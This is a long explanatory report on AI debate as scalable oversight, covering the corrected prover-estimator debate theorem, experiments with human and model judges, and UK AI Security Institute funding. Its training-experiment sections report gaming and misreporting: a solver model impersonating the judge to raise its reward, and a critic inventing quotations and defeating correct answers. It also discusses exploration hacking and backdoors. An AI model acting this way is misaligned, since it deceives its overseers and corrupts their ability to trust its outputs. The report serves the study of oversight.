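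That definition contained a mistake that invalidated the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and they are listed as authors on the July 2026 version. The old definition limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, meaning his estimate for each subclaim given the answers before it. The new one limits only the errors in his marginal probabilities, meaning his overall estimate for each subclaim.

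For example, suppose a claim holds if at least two of three pieces of evidence are sound, and all three are. If Bob gives each piece an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has about a 0.03% chance of failing, which easily meets the old standard. But he could instead say that the pieces fail in pairs, with a 0.5% chance for each of the three pairs. Each piece still has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the claim now has a 1.5% chance of failing. The old definition left out this case because once one piece has failed, Bob's estimate for the next is far from the truth.

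So ρ is 1.5 for that argument. Under the new definition it can't be less than 1 if the subclaims make any difference to the answer. For a claim that needs six of ten sound pieces of evidence, with all ten sound, it is 2. For the hundred-step argument it is 100, because Bob can say that exactly one step fails and so turn 100 errors of 0.01 into an error of 1. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ matches a quantity that theorists already study, called fractional block sensitivity.)

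The correction makes stability a matter of degree. If *r* is set to 1/ρ, an honest Alice can count on a payoff of 1/ρ^(*d*+1). A tree with ten subclaims to each claim and six rounds of splitting has a million claims at the bottom. The honest payoff is 1/128 if every claim needs six of its ten subclaims, but one in ten million if every claim needs all ten. The second payoff is lower than the one-in-a-million chance of finding a single flaw by picking a bottom claim at random.

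### What the theorem guarantees

Let *L*(*x*) be the right answer to a question *x*, and *A*(*x*) Alice's answer. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions whose right answer, yes or no, has a written proof that people could check with enough patience. An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her way of splitting the question must be ρ-stable. Each of these two conditions may fail on a share γ of questions.

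In its corrected form, the theorem has two halves:

- Completeness: on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest Alice can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however powerful Bob is.
- Soundness: for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob of limited size who holds her expected payoff, averaged over questions, below P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)]/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)] is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly, and η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. If Alice is right 70% of the time, she therefore gets at most about 70% of the honest payoff. Soundness doesn't depend on stability or on Alice knowing the answers to her own subclaims.

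Completeness holds because Bob can dilute a lie only by a limited amount. If his opening estimate is off by *e*, he reduces Alice's starting reward by at most *e*/ρ^(*d*+1). To stay consistent, he has to misestimate at least one subclaim by *e*/ρ, then one of its subclaims by *e*/ρ², and so on. Alice follows the largest error down each time. At the bottom, the error is still at least *e*/ρ^*d* and is judged at full weight, so Bob loses more than he saved. If he gives up the lie earlier, his estimates become inconsistent and Alice is rewarded in that round.

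Brown-Cohen and colleagues then assume that Alice commits to a strategy and Bob finds the best reply, a setup known as a Stackelberg game. To imitate this in training, they recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The corrected proof shows that if stability and Alice's knowledge each fail on at most a share ε of questions, Alice is wrong on a share smaller than 5ε once training is close enough to equilibrium.

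A developer could also use Alice's average payoff to check whether training had worked. If Bob's strategy is close to the best reply to Alice's, a payoff close to 1/ρ^(*d*+1) would imply that she is nearly always right. A dishonest Alice could earn just as much against a badly trained Bob. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the winner of any particular debate may be wrong.

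### What the estimator costs

The soundness proof has to show that a suitable Bob exists. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If a simple test built from Alice's strategy can tell his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them to reduce the difference and repeats the check. A standard result about gradient descent limits the number of adjustments. Once no such test remains, Alice can hardly do better than chance at predicting which way Bob is wrong.

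This procedure is impractical because each adjustment compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which take exponential time to find. The theorem therefore shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but training has to find him another way. UK AISI thinks the exponential time is probably unavoidable in general and has asked researchers to prove this or find a counterexample.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's. In complexity theory that can still allow a very large gap. If *q* is the number of subclaims per claim and *n* the size of the question, the corrected proof gives Bob a size proportional to

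*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η².

For *q* = 10, the factor 2^(3*q*) is about a billion. The error η must also be small compared with the honest payoff. If that payoff is 1/128 and η is 1% of it, 1/η² is about 164 million. The product of these two factors alone is more than 10¹⁷. The theorem gives an upper bound that covers every possible Alice, and Bob often needs much less. In the hundred-step example, he only has to divide one error by 100. But the theorem gives little reason to expect a practical estimator to need little compute.

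The gain appears when the full proof is very long. In plain recursive debate, Bob guesses where to look, so he would need about as many debates as the proof has steps to catch a single flaw. With stable arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can choose the number of rounds so that the reward for honesty is about 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the question. For a question of size 1,000 with a billion-step proof, training would need about a thousand debates to produce a useful signal instead of a billion, ignoring constants.

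### Independent evidence

Stable arguments need some redundancy. The paper provides it by supporting each judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and going with the majority, a method John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Scientists do something similar when they combine many studies, then drop each one in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

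If three pieces of evidence are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the judge more questions can't establish independence, which requires knowing how the evidence came about.

If a developer replaces a fragile argument with a majority vote over supporting evidence, the new question has the same answer as the old one only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If they aren't, the debate could work as the theorem describes and still reward a false answer, which weakens the claim that stability affects only usefulness. UK AISI considers human judgement especially risky here, because judges tend to share the same biases.

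### Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The main criticism in the comments came from Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had described the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. She was impressed by the technical work, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She found the words "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors would change them in the next version. The July 2026 version has the same title.

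Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case, asked Barnes why. He wondered whether she already knew that obfuscation threatened only completeness, or thought the Bob in the proof was too inefficient to matter. Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post, and that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. It is easy to stop dishonest obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is stopping them without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same.

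The authors acknowledge in the paper that the protocol can't tell true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, and the announcement left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving agreed in his reply to Barnes. He wanted more experiments with people and more datasets built to provoke obfuscated arguments, because he thought most later studies had been too weak to detect the problem.

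Barnes's point is a good reason not to read the theorem as a solution to the 2020 problem. The protocol still improves on ignoring suspicious arguments, because Bob's estimates identify which ones are suspicious, so nobody has to decide that in advance. The payoff also gives Alice a reason to choose a stable argument if she knows one.

How much this helps depends on how often such arguments exist. Barnes had some hope, because her recipe for obfuscating an arbitrary claim might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. The honest players in her experiments might also have lost through poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find things a model knows but can't defend with a short, stable argument. Her example, which she credited to Christiano, was a model that has learned to translate a language without ever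 seeing a translation.

She also said she would like a different kind of protocol, one that accepts a long, fragile argument if the debaters can quickly tell which branch contains a flaw and rejects it if they cannot. For example, a mathematician who understands why a primality test works can soon tell whether a proposed step in the proof is right, but nobody can quickly tell whether a claim that some range of numbers contains no factor of RSA-2048 is right. Prover-estimator debate treats the two arguments alike if they are equally unstable.

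Another reader asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes correctly answered that the 2025 definition excluded any proof in which every step has to be correct, because errors can add up. The corrected definition allows such proofs in principle, but the reward for honesty shrinks so fast that the practical difficulty remains.

Pfau suggested using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to measure how often stable arguments exist. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau could not say what independent evidence would look like in that case.

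One commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both players can draw on the same knowledge, as two copies of one model would, and that Bob may need access to Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a different or stronger model, she may win with arguments that Bob can't counter.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges who always find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could phrase them to make the judge's answers inconsistent. If Bob predicts those answers, his estimates become inconsistent and Alice gains from that, but if he keeps his estimates consistent, he disagrees with the judge and loses at the end. Irving called systematic bias a big issue and pointed to his work on protocols that tolerate some of it. He was particularly worried about companies using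 scalable oversight to automate safety research, because people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

### Human judgement as a black box

The theorem treats the judge as an oracle, as the 2023 protocols did, so theorists can use only proofs that relativise. A proof relativises if it still works when every party can consult the same black box, whatever is inside it. Irving discussed this restriction in *The need to relativise in debate*, a post from 26 June 2025.

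The proof that a single adviser can reach PSPACE fails this test because it turns the judge's procedure into algebra. If true is 1 and false is 0, "*A* and *B*" becomes *A* × *B*, and "not *A*" becomes 1 − *A*. These formulas also work for numbers that have no meaning in the logic, so if *A* is 3 and *B* is 5, *A* × *B* is 15.

The judge uses such values to catch lies. Two different formulas in one variable whose highest power is 10 can agree at ten values at most. If the judge picks a value at random from a million, an adviser who has substituted a false formula has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping detection.

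Suppose one step of the procedure asks a person whether a scientific study has an obvious flaw. The person can answer yes or no about an actual study, but there is no known formula for the answer. The algebraic proof needs to evaluate this step at 3, which a person can't do. Prover-estimator debate works without a formula because it only asks the judge ordinary questions and compares the answers with Bob's probabilities.

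Rewriting a problem algebraically could also make the stability condition too easy to meet. Irving pointed out in the comments on the announcement that theorists can rewrite a problem so that each value follows from many others, which then count as independent evidence. The argument then meets the condition, but it may rest on questions that neither player can answer. The theorem rules this out by requiring an honest Alice to know the answer to every subclaim.

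### Open questions and the work of 2026

In prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, can't make counterarguments, which were part of the original game's appeal. In the 2018 holiday debate, an estimator could have lowered the probability that the trip was possible but couldn't have mentioned the passport. UK AISI asked theorists to restore counterarguments, and perhaps cross-examination, without allowing obfuscation again. The July 2026 version of the paper still lists the lack of counterarguments as a limitation and leaves open whether Bob could be much smaller.

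Two more of UK AISI's questions are about loosening the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that both players already know the right answer at any fragile point in an argument. The institute suspects that honest mistakes at such points do less damage than deliberate ones, so a protocol that prevented only deliberate mistakes might need less stability. It also wants a definition of honesty weaker than correctness. The theorem currently guarantees nothing about questions with no perfect answer, where people would settle for the model's best guess.

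The institute had also asked whether its definition of stability was the right one. The 2026 correction shows that the original definition was not. In the corrected proof, the bound on Bob's computation still grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per claim.

Other theorists have asked whether oversight needs a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single efficient prover convinces an efficient judge about a computation that consults an oracle. Earlier proofs of this kind mostly dealt with computations without an oracle, so the extension is relevant to tasks that depend on human judgement. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites both this work and the prover-estimator protocol. In cryptography, rewinding means returning a prover to an earlier state and asking a different question, which resembles the cross-examination of saved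 copies.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that the opponent is essential. If the honest opponent in a debate is efficient, the judge can in effect play its part, and the debate reduces to a single-prover exchange with the same guarantees. The paper uses this to extend a limit on privacy from single provers to debates. Privacy here means that a prover can show that a solution exists without revealing it. In a debate, the solution has to stay hidden from the opponent and the judge together, since they may cooperate.

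That reduction doesn't obviously apply to prover-estimator debate. It assumes one fixed opponent who can face any prover, but the 2025 proof constructs a different Bob for each Alice after she has chosen her strategy. A judge who wanted to do without Bob would first have to find the right Bob for that Alice, and the only known general construction takes exponential time.

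## Tests of debate with people and language models, 2018 to 2026

The proofs about debate assume that honest arguments win, that training leads debaters to make them, and that judges don't keep making the same mistake. UK AISI's alignment team planned to combine theory about training with evidence from actual training. UK AISI also asked outside researchers to test new protocols, with people as debaters where language models were not yet capable enough. Such tests are awkward to design because the researchers have to know the right answer, but the judge must not be able to work it out alone.

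### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In the first test, in 2018, Irving and colleagues had two agents each reveal a few pixels of an image to a judge model that saw only those pixels. The debates helped the judge classify images more accurately.

Later researchers mostly used reading comprehension. The debaters read a short story and argue for different answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Julian Michael and colleagues tested both methods with human judges in 2023. The judges were less accurate under consultancy, and many of their errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

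In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it, which is close to chance. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges identified the truth more often. This supports the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions that a passage of text can settle.

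Hiding the story from the judge gives the researchers an answer key and a judge who knows less than the debaters, even if the debaters are no better at reasoning. But an honest debater can close that gap by quoting the decisive sentence, which the judge understands as well as the debater does. Debate theorists are more worried about a judge who has all the facts and still can't follow why they support the answer, and a quotation wouldn't help with that. The hidden-text tests are therefore good evidence that competition reveals facts, but weak evidence about debaters who reason better than the judge. A question that one sentence can settle also leaves little room for an obfuscated argument.

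Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the benefit of debate shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. They also describe a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in which weaker models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate had little or no advantage over consultancy when nothing was hidden from the judge.

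### Judges who can see the whole question

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when debate helps a judge who has all the information. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a grid puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer alone, while in debate a critic also said whether it agreed. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

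| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points, within chance |
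| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points, within chance |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain when debate helped. Qwen3.5-35B outscored its judge by 13 points at solving problems, but its criticism did not help, while Qwen3.5-122B outscored its judge by only 8.5 points and its criticism did. The main effect of debate was that judges approved fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule.

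These results measure the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. They do not show that honesty wins a zero-sum game, because the critic was free to agree with the answer. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post on the same work, objected that the format was not adversarial debate and that it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The respondent agreed that it was not adversarial.

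In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. The comparison across judges used only one pair of models. The method also depends on the two models disagreeing. If they share a mistake, or both hide something, the judge gets no warning.

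Scaling studies measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap in skill between overseer and model grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared debate with the party game Mafia, a search for back doors in code, and a wargame. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in skill, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen model became stronger, according to Elasky and colleagues.

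### Training models by debate

Most of these experiments tested debate only as a way of questioning models that had already been trained. During training, a debater has many more chances to discover what fools the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to debate about stories the judge could not see. Michael explained in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that they first trained a well-calibrated judge because the AI judge in earlier work had accepted a lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, but no form of consultancy significantly improved its accuracy in this way.

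*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without the hidden text. RLAIF is training on the verdicts of an AI judge, and reward hacking means earning good verdicts without doing the task well. The Google DeepMind team, which includes Jonah Brown-Cohen, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. One copy of the model, Alice, solved the problem, and another, Bob, argued that her solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and each copy's reward was its share of the votes. In a comparison run, Alice worked without Bob.

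Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By the time training was 30% complete, she did this in about 90% of her answers. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Alice's peak accuracy on new problems was only slightly higher with Bob (74.7%) than without (72.6%), and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers with no answer key can't tell when to stop training. The researchers also saw no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and his co-authors had feared in 2018. When they matched earlier versions of each player against later ones, both players seemed to improve at first and then level off.

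Bob did not become honest, however. His usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. But he received more reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer, and by the end he rarely conceded. In early experiments without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the team limited his critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When the team weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

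Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with smaller models in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case, was on the team. In the longer debates, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. The solver's accuracy still rose, presumably because the judge was more likely to accept better solutions. The published curves come from a single run, and Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training.

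The original game works even if Bob isn't honest and attacks everything Alice says, as long as his attacks on correct answers fail. In the run by Wells and colleagues, many of those attacks succeeded. A developer who wants only a good solver might accept this, but the safety case also uses debates to check the agent's work after training, and a critic who can defeat correct answers makes those verdicts much less useful.

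Another DeepMind experiment suggests that persuading the judge is part of the difficulty. The team gave the training system labels showing which solutions were correct and rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict. Bob improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify the solutions itself. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

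It's unclear how much training the critic needs. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), who work with the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated training without changing any model. For each of 28 problems, they sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and favoured those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critic corrected this. Selecting stronger critiques as well made no measurable difference.

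Kenton and colleagues got a different result in preliminary training runs, where a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. This may be because a solver in training can learn a trick that works against the same critic on every question, while selecting from 50 samples carries nothing over from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation of its method. Actual training is the better guide here, although neither result is firm.

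None of these runs tested exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that training would reward. In the closest test, DeepMind instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. Alice sometimes revealed the instruction by writing that she was supposed to give a wrong answer, and honest solutions were still easy to find and reward during training.

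### Prover-estimator debate with small models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), a paper for an AAAI symposium, describes the first attempt to train language models to play prover-estimator debate. Both players began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The researchers also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The players debated answers to reading-comprehension questions, and larger models stood in for the judge at the end of each debate.

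The players learned almost nothing. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly at or below zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural, and not merely one of scale. They argue that the game rewards honest play, but that the gradual adjustments of ordinary training don't lead to it. Their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. They list model size among the likely causes, and their largest run took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. They also write that the agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but by their own measurements, the 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed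 from its starting point.

The experiment also departed from the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the estimator gains exactly what the prover loses. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator on the larger models' verdicts about each subclaim. Those verdicts should have made the estimator's task easier, so its failure suggests that the models lacked the necessary skill. The theorem guarantees a reward only to an honest prover who can split a question sensibly and answer every part, which these models could not do. A developer using debate on questions nobody can answer would also have no such verdicts for most subclaims.

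The protocol's main purpose therefore remains untested. Guan and Hou kept the debates short and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The larger training experiments used simpler games, in which the critic attacks a whole solution, and none measured how often an argument is stable enough for the theorem to apply. Competition mathematics also favours honest debaters, because a critic can often point to a specific wrong step. For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether their results carry over to tasks with no checkable answer.

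### People as judges

The training experiments all used AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology, and no text was hidden from the judges. About half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. In the basic experiment, reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little with a lone consultant, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

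This is better evidence than the reading tests gave that debate can help people who know less than the debaters. But the judges were still wrong more than two times in five, on questions with only two possible answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question first brought no further gain.

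Carro and colleagues also tested a proposal by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that diverse juries could protect debate against judges' systematic errors. In panels of seven copies of one AI model, members switched from correct minority views 16.5% of the time but from wrong ones only 8.6% of the time, so discussion tended to eliminate correct minority views. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and members switched from correct minority views 11.1% of the time and from wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Larger panels were not significantly more accurate than smaller ones.

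Debates affected individual AI judges very differently. With no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who used a model in place of human judges, as in the safety case, would therefore have to check whether arguments change the model's answers as they change people's, as well as whether its answers match theirs beforehand.

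In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for human errors that a debater could exploit. They asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, technical jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

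The team kept only tricks that had also swayed at least one of six AI models, so a randomly chosen trick would probably have less effect. But training would also select for effective tricks, as Bob's long critiques showed. How much this favours dishonesty is less clear, because an honest debater can use jargon too, and Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used tricks.

They also found that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference. The study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

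Only 30% of people correctly identified the side using a trick, and those who did were less likely to choose it. People who justified their verdict with physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them towards evidence, but nobody in the study used one.

The debaters in these two human studies were told to argue for a side but weren't trained to beat the people judging them. Khan and colleagues came closer by making their debaters more persuasive, but their judges could rely on quotations from a story. None of these experiments combined trained debaters, human judges and questions that a quotation can't settle, although the safety case depends on all three.

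## Money, mandate and grants at the UK institute, 2025 to 2026

An experiment with trained debaters, human judges and hard questions would need several years of steady funding, as would work on the missing proofs. In Britain, that funding came through an institute whose main job was testing AI models. Three months before the alignment team published its agenda, ministers renamed the institute and publicly described its purpose more narrowly.

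### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he wanted it to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also presented the change as a way to build public confidence in AI and so speed up its use across the economy.

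He promised that the institute's work "won't change". None of his examples had much to do with supervising systems whose work people can't check. However, Kyle told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Alignment research deals with the first kind of risk, so it was still within the institute's remit.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national-security uses of AI, and argued that the systems' security weaknesses make such uses dangerous. That is a serious objection to putting these models in defence systems, but it doesn't show that the UK institute's new name harmed theoretical research. The team published its work on debate in May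 and June, and that summer the UK institute opened a fund for alignment research outside government.

### Budget, staff and status

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute gave its budget as £66 million a year. It also had priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May put total government funding for the institute at £360 million, without stating the period. At £66 million a year, the institute and the taskforce before it would have spent about £200 million in their first three years, so the £360 million probably includes money ministers had promised for later years.

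According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, ministers committed another £500 million in the November 2026 Budget to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The money was not for the institute alone, and ministers did not say how they would divide it. They did not list alignment theory among its purposes.

In a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said the institute had close to 100 technical staff and about 250 people altogether. The New York Times report's figure of "roughly 100 employees" probably covers only the technical staff. Apart from senior leaders, technical staff could earn up to £145,000 a year, and many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Five theory researchers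 on the maximum salary would cost £725,000 a year in pay, about 1% of the institute's budget.

The institute is a directorate, a division of a ministry, and still has no power to regulate. Irving said both the government that founded it and its successor had supported it well, and that it could work on what it thought important. But it adjusts to ministers' priorities, and he acknowledged it is not formally insulated from politics.

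In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). The move put the institute closer to the centre of power and showed how easily a Prime Minister can change who it answers to.

Its leaders changed as well. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, had replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer interpreted the appointment as cementing the focus on national security. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director. Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in government departments, became chief strategy officer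 (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). None of the three came from alignment research. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had become the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and split her time between the two jobs, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025).

Irving was still chief scientist in June 2026 but no longer held the title in December. He has left the institute, and he and Pfau helped found the nonprofit Resolution in 2026.

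### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

The institute launched its fund, the Alignment Project, in summer 2025 with over £15 million. Irving (2025) said the aim was to bring more independent ideas and expertise into alignment. Researchers from any discipline can apply for up to £1 million. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that the institute oversees the choice of projects and offers computing power and mentorship. That autumn, the institute held a three-day conference in London, where people new to alignment could work through unfamiliar approaches with experienced researchers.

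UK AISI runs the fund with a coalition that includes its Canadian and Australian counterparts, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn also lists Anthropic, the public research funder UKRI and the Safe AI Fund.

In November 2025 Irving reported that he and the alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries. They considered about 100 very promising but were £13–17 million short of what they needed to fund them. He appealed publicly for more backers.

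The first awards came on 20 February 2026. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund had reached £27 million and would support 60 projects in eight countries. The increase of about £12 million nearly matched the lower end of Irving's funding gap, but about 40 of the promising projects still seem to have gone unfunded. The grants averaged about £450,000. A hundred grants of that size would have cost £45 million, while Irving's figures imply a total of about £30 million for the promising projects, so the winners probably asked for more than the average promising applicant.

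OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. This creates a conflict of interest, because the institute also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI said its contribution would increase the number of projects without affecting how the institute chose them, according to Particle.news. The conflict is less worrying for theory than for testing, because a proof about debate doesn't favour one company over another. The greater risk is that companies stop paying, since much of the first round's money came from outside donors, whose support ministers can't guarantee.

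The government expected a second round to open in summer 2026, but the institute does not appear to have announced any awards from it by December. By then the first round's projects had been running for ten months at most, and new theory usually takes longer, so it is too early to judge that round by its results.

### What the fund asks complexity theorists to do

The fund's research agenda covers several fields, including complexity theory, information theory and game theory. The first problem under complexity theory is how to improve debate. UK AISI asks for work on the gaps in prover-estimator debate and for a protocol that prevents exploration hacking, perhaps by letting debaters extend a correct answer that could still be better. Other complexity theory problems have little to do with debate, and two of them build on work by Christiano and ARC.

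One of these is about backdoors, which make a model behave normally except on a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If a defender can quickly learn the model's normal behaviour from clean examples, they can train a fresh copy and compare the two on each new input, and a disagreement may reveal the trigger. Models that are easy to relearn are therefore easy to defend. But nobody can quickly relearn a large language model, so theorists want to know whether some natural class of models is easy to defend even though it is hard to learn.

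The other problem applies ARC's heuristic arguments to failures too rare to find by testing. If a model fails on one input in 8 million, a test of 80,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including a failure. A researcher who understood the model's structure might notice that it fails only when three conditions hold together. If each holds for one input in 200 and they seem unrelated, the researcher can estimate the failure rate as 1/200³, or one in 8 million, without observing a failure. UK AISI wants a way to write such estimates so that a machine can check them, even if no person can follow them. It would welcome a method too slow to run on any real computer if the theory behind it were interesting.

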